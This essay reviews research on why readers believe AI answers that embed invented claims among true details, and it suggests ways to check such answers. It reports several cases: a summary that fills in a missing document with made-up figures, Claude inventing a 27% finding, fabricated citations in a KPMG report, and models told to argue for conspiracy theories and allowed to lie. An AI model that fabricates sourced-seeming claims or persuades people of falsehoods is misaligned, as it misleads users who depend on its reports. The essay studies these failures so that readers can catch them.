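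If jurors followed Bayes' rule, they would give little weight to a detail that anyone could guess. Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997) ran the closest test of this, using testimony about a convenience store robbery. First, 50 students listed or rated things that people typically buy in such a shop. Another 283 people then read about the robbery and the trial, in which two eyewitnesses disagreed. Each witness gave a typical detail, an unusual one or none.

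Either sort of detail improved the jurors' opinion of a witness if the opposing witness gave none. The jurors gave some credit even for details that a person could have guessed. A reader who did the same would credit an assistant for repeating a filename. The result doesn't refute the Bayesian account, because an unusual detail is strong evidence only if the juror knows it is correct. A witness can make up an unusual purchase as easily as an ordinary one.

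### Details that make a story seem more likely

A longer story has more ways to be wrong, because the probability that A and B are both true can't be higher than the probability of A alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

People often break this rule when the added detail fits what they already know. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, Linda studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. According to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011), 85% of respondents chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well an option resembles the description and use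 that in place of probability.

One objection is that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem in another experiment, which the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes. One group of forecasters judged the chance that two countries would suspend diplomatic relations. A separate group gave a higher probability to an invasion followed by such a suspension. Neither group saw the other's statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to exclude an invasion.

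Another possible explanation for the result in this version is that the longer statement reminded the forecasters who read it of a cause that the others hadn't considered. If so, the others underestimated the probability of the shorter statement because they failed to imagine how it could come true. Critics have also pointed out that "probable" has several meanings in everyday speech. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the error much less often when asked how many people in a group fit each description.

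The facts about Linda are true within the problem, and they make an unsupported claim about her seem likely because the claim fits them. The true fragments in the Hartwell summary may have a similar effect. They describe a board meeting, where a reader expects a budget, a vote and an appointment. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments show the effect of a detail that fits a description, but they didn't compare true descriptions with false ones, so a false description of Linda might have made the claim seem just as likely.

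Trusting a detailed report can be rational despite the conjunction rule. Adding detail makes it less likely that every part of the report is right, but it can also show that the speaker had access to the facts. The extra detail in the Linda problem can't show this, because nobody in the problem has inside knowledge of her job. In a summary of minutes, detail can be evidence that the assistant read them, because an assistant that has read them will know more than one that hasn't.

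### When the rest of the sentence fits

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although most of them know the story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson first tested this "Moses illusion" in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews that study and the research that followed.

Erickson and Mattson told people that some questions might be unanswerable, then included four that contained a wrong name or term. People who knew the correct facts still answered these as if nothing was wrong 52.3% of the time. When the researchers reworded the questions as true-or-false statements, the rate fell to 26.5%. The wrong name also had to be close to the right one; nobody accepted that Nixon, rather than Noah, took the animals on the Ark.

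Ten years later, Reder and Kusbit tested four explanations. Across their five experiments, people missed the wrong term in 24% to 35% of the altered questions, according to a table in Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, summarise how the results ruled out three of the four:

- People might notice the error and politely ignore it. If so, answering the intended question should take more effort than objecting to the wrong name. In fact, people were faster and made fewer mistakes when their instructions were to overlook such errors.
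- They might skip the wrong word. But people spent at least as long reading it when they missed the error as when they caught it.
- They might fail to recall the relevant fact. Studying the facts beforehand made people faster and better at answering ordinary questions, but no better at noticing wrong terms.

The remaining explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a question with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. The Ark, the animals and the number of each kind all belong to the story, and Moses is a biblical figure like Noah, so enough of the question fits.

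Later research has reproduced the illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people, using multiple-choice questions that always included an option for "can't be answered". People still gave the tempting answer to 49% of the altered questions in the first experiment and 53% in the second. In the second, the rate stayed above half even for questions whose correct facts the person knew. In the third, some people won 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They gave the tempting answer to an average of 8.05 of 20 altered questions, compared with 9.58 for people with no money at stake. Lack of effort can therefore explain only a small part of the illusion.

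Extra time helps somewhat more. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, had 100 people answer each question within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then answer again with no time limit. People handled 20.4% of the altered questions correctly the first time and 35.9% the second time, and got about nine in ten of the ordinary questions right both times. Across three experiments, people who fell for an altered question were less confident than when they answered an ordinary one, even under time pressure. They seem to have had some sense that something was wrong but answered anyway.

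#### Warnings and specific knowledge

Drawing attention to the right word can make people more suspicious of questions in general without making them better at telling altered questions from sound ones. In one of Kamas and colleagues' experiments, students first studied the correct facts, with one word in capitals. When questioned later, they missed 24% of the wrong terms if the capitals had been on the word that was later replaced ("NOAH took two animals"), and 33% if they had been on the answer ("Noah took TWO animals"). But capitalizing the word that was later replaced also made students slightly more likely to reject sound questions, and their measured ability to tell the two kinds of question apart did not differ significantly.

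Specific information worked better. According to Büttner's table, Kamas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which another question came just before the altered one. People missed 30% of the errors when that question highlighted a difference between the right and wrong terms, and 42% when it was irrelevant. Something similar may be true of AI answers, where a general warning that the assistant makes mistakes could lead users to doubt everything equally.

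Of all this research, the Moses illusion comes closest in form to a partially grounded hallucination, because the reader misses a false detail among true ones. But it requires a reader who already knows the right answer. If the summary had called Priya Shah the treasurer, partial matching could explain why the user missed the error. It can't explain why the user believes the budget is $4.2 million, because the user has no memory of the real budget to compare it with.

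Failing to notice a contradiction can also harm a person's later memory of the facts, as Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion*. Beucler and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people who have seen an altered question become less accurate when later asked for the correct name. A user who overlooks a wrong job title in a summary might therefore be less sure of the right one afterwards.

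### Photographs that prove nothing

When people can't check a claim against memory, related information can make it more believable even if the information is "nonprobative", meaning that it proves nothing. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed this with the names of celebrities, some obscure, in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*. "Truthiness" is the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for a feeling of truth that doesn't depend on facts.

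Half of the participants judged whether each person was alive, and the other half whether each was dead. Half of the names came with a photograph of the person at work. One showed John Key, then prime minister of New Zealand, at a podium with microphones and a flag. The researchers ran the experiment with 92 students in New Zealand and repeated it with 48 in Canada. In both countries, people were more likely to answer "true" for an unfamiliar name if it came with a photograph. The effect was similar for "alive" and "dead", even though every photograph showed the person alive.

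Another experiment, with 54 students, is more relevant to written answers because some of the students saw short descriptions instead of photographs. The one for Key would have been "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The descriptions raised belief about as much as the photographs did. They were accurate but had no bearing on whether the person was alive, so the experiment shows fairly directly that true details can make a claim more believable even when they are irrelevant to it. It differs from the Hartwell case because the students didn't recognise the names and couldn't tell whether the descriptions were correct.

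In the last experiment, 70 students judged general knowledge claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". A photograph of macadamia nuts made them more likely to answer "true", and again the effect showed up mainly with difficult claims. All participants had to answer quickly, within three seconds in the celebrity experiments. The effect could be weaker for someone reading a summary of board minutes, who has more time to think.

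*The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that the feeling can last. But its strength depends on the setting. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), Newman, Garry and colleagues describe eight further experiments in which they gave people claims with related photographs, unrelated photographs or none. In the first, with 208 people, the related photographs shifted answers towards "true" by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. The effect disappeared when each person saw only one kind of item, such as claims that all had related photographs.

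That pattern supports an explanation based on fluency, the ease with which people process information. A photograph of a thermometer makes a claim about thermometers easier to think about, and people take this ease as a sign that the claim is true. They notice the ease only when other claims are harder to think about. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) consider this the best-supported explanation. The main alternative is that people search the photograph for anything that seems to support the claim. For example, they might notice a silvery liquid in the thermometer and take it for magnesium.

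If the fluency explanation is right, the effect may not occur when a user reads a single AI answer with nothing to compare it to. It would be more likely in a long answer that mixes familiar and unfamiliar subjects, or in a set of summaries where only some contain names the user knows.

### Lies set in true stories

People who lie seem to expect true details to help them. In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* (2019), Verigin, Meijer and colleagues asked 194 people online to rate their skill at deceiving others from 1 to 10. They classed the 68 who gave themselves 8 or more as "good liars" and the 51 who gave themselves 3 or less as "poor liars". Given a list of ten strategies, the good liars were more likely than the poor liars to choose embedding a lie in an otherwise truthful story. The groups differed more on this strategy than on any other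 the researchers reported.

Other answers in the same survey support this less clearly. When people described their strategies in their own words, before seeing the list, 28% of the good liars and 14% of the poor ones mentioned using truthful information, but the difference across all the groups was not statistically significant. A person's rating was also not significantly linked to whether they had told an embedded lie in the previous 24 hours.

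More importantly, nobody checked whether the "good liars" really fooled people. They may think they are good at it because they lie more often, or because nobody has told them that they failed. The survey shows what people believe about lying, but it doesn't prove that true details help.

*Embedding lies into truthful stories does not affect their quality* (Verigin, Meijer and Vrij, 2020) describes a later experiment in which 111 people gave a statement that was entirely true, entirely made up, or true except for one fabricated part. The fabricated part was no more detailed in a true story than in an invented one. If embedding a lie in a true story makes it more convincing, the reason is probably how listeners react to the true parts, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone believed the statements.

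### Telling the explanations apart

Fluency, partial matching and reasoning about the source all predict that the Hartwell summary will be convincing, but they make different predictions when its details change.

| Change to the Hartwell case | Reasoning about the source | Fluency | Partial matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the reader that the details came from the filename and request | Trust in the budget falls | Little change | Little change |
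| Add a true detail that the user knows but didn't supply | Trust rises sharply | Trust rises as it would for any familiar detail | No direct effect on the budget claim |
| Add a related detail that the user can't check | The effect depends on whether the reader thinks the assistant would invent it | Trust rises if the detail makes the meeting easier to imagine | No effect |
| Give a person the wrong job title | Trust falls if the reader notices | An easy style makes the error easier to miss | The reader may miss it if the title is close to the right one |

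The existing experiments don't all support the same explanation. In Bell and Loftus's second experiment, the defence witness's details mattered only when the other witness admitted she couldn't remember them. This suggests that jurors were comparing the witnesses' memories, because details that simply made the testimony easier to imagine should have helped in both versions. But reasoning about the source can't explain why the same photograph made people more willing to believe either claim about a celebrity, that they were alive or that they were dead, since a photograph can't be evidence for both.

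Fluency and partial matching can also work together. Song and Schwarz found that people fell for the Moses illusion less often when the question was harder to read. This supports an account in which people first check whether a question roughly matches what they know, and inspect it closely only if something seems wrong. Most AI answers are easy to read, which may make close inspection less likely.

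In *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, Paape (2024) proposes that two processes compete within the same person when they read a sentence such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". The reader might deliberately correct the sentence to what the writer must have meant, or might read it too superficially to notice the problem. Similarly, a user could reason carefully about whether the assistant had the file and still feel that the budget is plausible because everything around it is familiar.

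None of these experiments varied where a correct detail came from, so the main prediction of the Bayesian account needs a direct test. Researchers could give every reader the same summary, including an invented budget, and change only whether the user's request had mentioned the treasurer's resignation. Readers who consider the source should trust the budget more when the request didn't mention the resignation. If trust is the same in both versions, readers are either ignoring the source or relying on how familiar the details feel. A second version could highlight every detail that the assistant might have copied. If that lowers trust in the budget, the software could highlight those details for ordinary users. If it doesn't, correcting readers' assumption about the source won't be enough to lower their trust.

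## How well do readers catch these errors in AI answers?

Readers rate false AI answers lower than true ones, but the difference is small when an answer is only slightly wrong. Search results help readers catch errors, while the evidence on warnings is mixed. In known cases from real work, most of the people who recognised an error already knew the facts.

### Slightly wrong and seriously wrong answers

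*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 560 adults in the United States. It used 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and left out subjects such as politics and religion. For each question, one model wrote a correct answer, another wrote an answer with a minor hallucination, and a third wrote an answer with a major one. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 swapped these roles from question to question. The researchers checked by hand that the false answers were false, and kept a question only if two models agreed that neither false answer implied the correct one.

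Each person rated nine answers, three of each kind and each to a different question, from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to run a search themselves, using either a query the researchers had typed in or their own version of it.

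| Group | Correct answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

When people had no search results, they rated the slightly wrong answers closer to the correct ones than to the seriously wrong ones. Even the seriously wrong answers got an average rating of 3.01, the middle of the scale.

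Readers may have caught some of the errors even though the average rating was 3.66. Someone who spots one mistake in an otherwise sound answer might reasonably give it a 3 or a 4. Readers didn't have to point out what was wrong, so the ratings don't show who spotted a mistake and who noticed nothing.

The confidence ratings suggest that many readers were unsure. People without search results rated their confidence in their judgement at 3.91 out of 5 for correct answers, 3.74 for seriously wrong ones and 3.53 for slightly wrong ones. People who fall for the Moses illusion are also less confident than usual.

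People who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy difficult thinking gave lower ratings than others to the seriously wrong answers, but did no better on the slightly wrong ones. Even so, they were more confident in their judgements overall.

People probably catch fewer errors in everyday use than in this experiment, because the experiment kept asking them about accuracy. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who first rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline became better at telling true headlines from false ones. Someone who asks an AI to summarize board minutes usually wants to know what the board decided, and nobody reminds them to consider whether the summary is right.

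### What search results add

Search results roughly doubled the gap between correct and slightly wrong answers. The gap was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 when people were given them, and 0.74 when people searched for themselves.

The two search groups rated false answers about equally low, but only people who searched for themselves rated correct answers higher than the group without results. The quality of the results can't explain this, since about 91% of results in both groups contained at least one correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI system supplies evidence for its own answer. Another possibility is that people read results more carefully when they find them themselves, although this didn't help them catch more false answers, as careful reading should.

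Most of the search results contained a correct answer, but slightly wrong answers still averaged about 3.4. Some readers may have noticed the error and judged it minor. Others may have found a page on the right subject and taken it as confirmation, much as a reader might take the correct date in the Hartwell summary as a sign that the budget is right.

Search results also lowered people's overall rating of the model, which covered qualities such as competence and helpfulness, from 3.55 without results to 3.34 with supplied results and 3.33 when people did their own search. A company that helps users catch errors may therefore make its product less popular. The drop might be smaller in ordinary use, because two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were false.

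The experiment used questions whose answers anyone could find online. The Hartwell user couldn't check the details of a private meeting with a web search and would have to open the file instead. A search can also mislead when the same error has spread to other pages. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make it seem more credible.

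### Warnings and verification buttons

A year earlier, the same group tested warnings in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). They showed 419 people answers that were correct, slightly wrong or seriously wrong, with or without a warning that the model might hallucinate. The warning helped people tell hallucinations from correct answers. As in the later experiment, people rated the slightly wrong answers between the correct and the seriously wrong ones.

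A warning was less effective in an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a prompt from a list, and the assistant replied with false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

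The researchers also showed some participants a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and gave others a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some of those with the button had to click it. The remaining participants had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it.

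People who choose to check may already be more doubtful than those who don't, so the results for the optional button could partly reflect who clicked it. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't give separate results for it. All the information was also false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones, as search results did in Nahar and colleagues' study.

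The two studies of warnings don't necessarily conflict. People in the 2024 experiment judged a series of answers and could compare them, so the warning gave them a reason to look for differences. Liao and Sundar's participants read one reply from what they thought was a health service. Most people who use an assistant are in a situation closer to that of Liao and Sundar's participants, and they may stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

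Showing readers how certain a chatbot is may not help much either. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt, 2025) reports an experiment with 606 people in which this information did not significantly change their trust.

### When a model argues for something false

A longer conversation gives people more chances to notice errors, but it also gives the model more chances to persuade them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each person talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie.

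The models could substantially raise or lower people's belief in a conspiracy, and the researchers found that arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. People rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

Other results were more encouraging. Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy theory than when it argued for it, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. People also seemed more careful about what they passed on. Arguments for the theory had little effect on the content of the mock social media posts they wrote, while arguments against it made the posts much more accurate.

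Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that much of the persuasion came from false claims, and that true facts selected to support the theory were less persuasive. However, a model under that instruction may also argue less forcefully or concede more points, which would also make it less persuasive.

These results apply only loosely to a failed file upload, because the models were trying to change people's minds. The Hartwell user has no existing opinion about the budget and no opposing argument to weigh. Still, the experiments show that false information from a model doesn't reliably seem less trustworthy to people than true information.

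### Do more true details make an error harder to catch?

None of these experiments answers this question directly, because none kept one false claim fixed and changed only the number of true details around it. Nahar and colleagues varied how wrong an answer was, Liao and Sundar varied its tone, and Costello and colleagues varied which side the model argued.

Nahar and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of true details, since an answer with a minor error probably contains more correct material than one with a major error. But the error is also smaller, and a different model wrote each version. Readers may have judged the slightly wrong answers less harshly because of the true details, because the error mattered less, or because it was more believable.

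A direct test could give every reader a summary with the same false budget of $4.2 million and zero, three or six true details. Neutral filler should replace the missing details to keep the summaries equally long, because length alone might affect trust. Readers should judge only the budget figure. If they rated the whole summary, six true details would probably raise its score even among people who thought the budget was wrong, which is the same flaw that factual precision has.

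### Published errors

In October 2025, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on the use of AI agents at well-known organisations. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reported that only 5 of the KPMG report's 45 citations accurately matched their sources. According to Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI*, 28 of the others pointed to real sources but had paraphrased titles or made-up parts, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also judged about half of the KPMG report's claims to be false or credited to the wrong source.

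Many of the claims attach an invented achievement to a real name. InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, gives the example of the airline Emirates, which KPMG credited with an intelligent chatbot called Sara that could change bookings by itself. Emirates does have an assistant called Sara, but it dates from 2023, doesn't use AI and can't change a booking. A reader who looked up the name would have found a real product and might have checked no further.

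Constantin (2026) recounts in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that four of the organisations in KPMG's AI report told the Financial Times it had misdescribed their use of AI. They were the bank UBS, Transport for London, Switzerland's national railway and the UK's National Health Service. KPMG withdrew the report. These organisations could recognise the errors at once because they knew what systems they had, but KPMG's clients, presumably the report's intended readers, did not have that knowledge.

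GPTZero sells software for finding AI errors, so it benefits from discoveries like this one. But the Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which AI system was involved, or to what extent. Its dates put GPTZero's investigation about seven and a half months after the report's publication.

During that time the false claims spread. InternetUA reports that some had already reached ChatGPT and Gemini. A reader who checked KPMG's account of UBS by asking a chatbot could have received the same false claim and mistaken it for independent confirmation.

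Expert readers can miss false references too. According to Fortune (2026), each of the 53 NeurIPS papers in Ansari's study had at least three reviewers. The fabricated references therefore got through at least 159 reviews. Some of these references were real ones with small changes, such as an initial expanded into a guessed first name.

The count of false references in published papers is weak evidence about what reviewers could catch if they tried. Reviewers mainly assess the research, and few are likely to look up every reference. The count also leaves out any false references that reviewers noticed and authors removed before publication.

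### The invented 27%

Whether an error is caught can depend on who happens to check the answer. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise one of Illingworth's own papers, on poetry and environmental change. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%, a finding that was not in the paper.

Illingworth wrote the paper with Kirsten Jack. They ran poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester and one in Bristol, and analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. The study was qualitative and did not look at memory, and the paper does not contain the 27% figure.

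Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was Illingworth's own. Illingworth thinks a precise figure such as 27% makes a sentence seem checked. The summary's one clue for other readers was that it dated the 2018 paper to 2019, which anyone with the full reference could have noticed in seconds. The Hartwell summary has no such clue because it copied every easily checked detail correctly.

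Illingworth doesn't say whether Claude had the full text of the paper. Claude may have had only a title, which would make this a missing-input failure like the Hartwell summary, or it may have had the text and invented a finding despite having access to the real ones.

Illingworth finds that models now make up references less often, and that the usual problem is a summary that overstates a real source. Illingworth cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts did. For 100 medical articles, summaries from three of the models were nearly five times as likely as expert summaries to contain broad generalisations. Readers have more trouble catching these overstatements than made-up references because the source exists and the numbers may all be correct.

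### Which checks work?

Nahar and colleagues' experiments with web searches support checking an answer against an outside source. Liao and Sundar's results support not relying on a warning to prompt that check. Researchers have not tested the following methods on people reading AI summaries of their own files. The argument for them is based on where the true details in such answers come from.

#### Leave out what the assistant already knew

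A reader can begin by crossing out everything in the answer that also appears in the filename or the request. In the Hartwell summary, this removes all six true fragments and leaves the four invented claims.

Crossing out the claims that make the summary look well informed takes only a few seconds, though it doesn't find errors. If nothing specific remains, the reader has learned nothing from the answer.

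#### Ask something only the file can answer

If the Hartwell user has the minutes open, or has heard from a colleague that the treasurer resigned, they can test the assistant. A good test question is one that the assistant would probably get wrong without the file.

| Question to the assistant | Chance of a right answer without the file | What a right answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| When did the board meet? | Very high, because the date is in the filename | Almost nothing |
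| Who missed the meeting? | Very high, because the name is in the request | Almost nothing |
| Did the board approve the budget? | At least half, by guessing | Very little |
| What staff changes do the minutes record? | Low | The assistant probably has the text |
| What is the last sentence of the minutes? | Almost zero | The assistant has at least the end of the text |

If a user wants to test whether the assistant knows that the treasurer resigned, an open question about staff changes works better than "Why did the treasurer resign?", which already mentions the resignation.

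A right answer shows only that the model received some of the text. The rest may be missing, and even a model with the whole document can invent details, as many did in Roig's study. It therefore helps to also ask about something the minutes don't cover, such as the cost of an office move that the board never discussed. If the model invents a cost, the reader has a clear reason to distrust its other figures.

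#### Hide the clues

A reader who doesn't know what a document contains can test whether the true details in a summary came from it by removing those details from the request. The Hartwell user could rename the file "scan_0047.pdf", start a new conversation and type only "Summarise this." If the new summary still identifies the Hartwell board and the meeting date, those details probably came from the document. Researchers who tested image models on telescope signals used neutral filenames for the same reason.

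The new conversation matters because an assistant could copy the details from earlier messages. Some services also remember previous chats, and the file's metadata may contain its title, so this method isn't completely reliable.

Comparing the second summary with the first can also reveal errors. If the first gives a budget of $4.2 million and the second gives $3.1 million, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a detail is correct, since a model can generate the same false detail twice.

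#### Find the passage

Illingworth asks the assistant for the original source of every number and every statement worth repeating, along with the exact sentence that supports it, then opens the source and looks for that sentence. This check is necessary because an assistant can invent the quotation too, as ChatGPT did with Guinzburg's essays.

For the Hartwell summary, the user would ask for the sentence that records the budget vote, then search the file for a few words from it. If the sentence isn't there, the claim has no visible support. Even if it is there, the user has to read the surrounding sentences, because a genuine quotation about the budget could leave out that the board rejected it.

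Opening the file may also show why an upload failed. If the user can't select or search the words on the page, the PDF is probably a scan, and the assistant may have received no text from it.

Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten. Checking the four claims left in the Hartwell summary would therefore take at least eight minutes. That could be longer than reading the meeting minutes themselves, so the summary may save no time. For a long report, the reader could check only the claims that would affect a decision.

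#### Give the assistant permission to leave a gap

Illingworth also recommends giving the assistant a standing instruction to mark anything it can't source as unverified and never to fill the gap. This is Illingworth's personal practice, but it resembles the instruction to abstain that Ahmed and colleagues gave an image model. Their instruction greatly reduced the model's mirages, but also made it decline many questions that came with the right image.

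Even an instruction that works well can't replace looking at the file, because readers can't tell from the wording alone whether an answer without an "unverified" label has any support.
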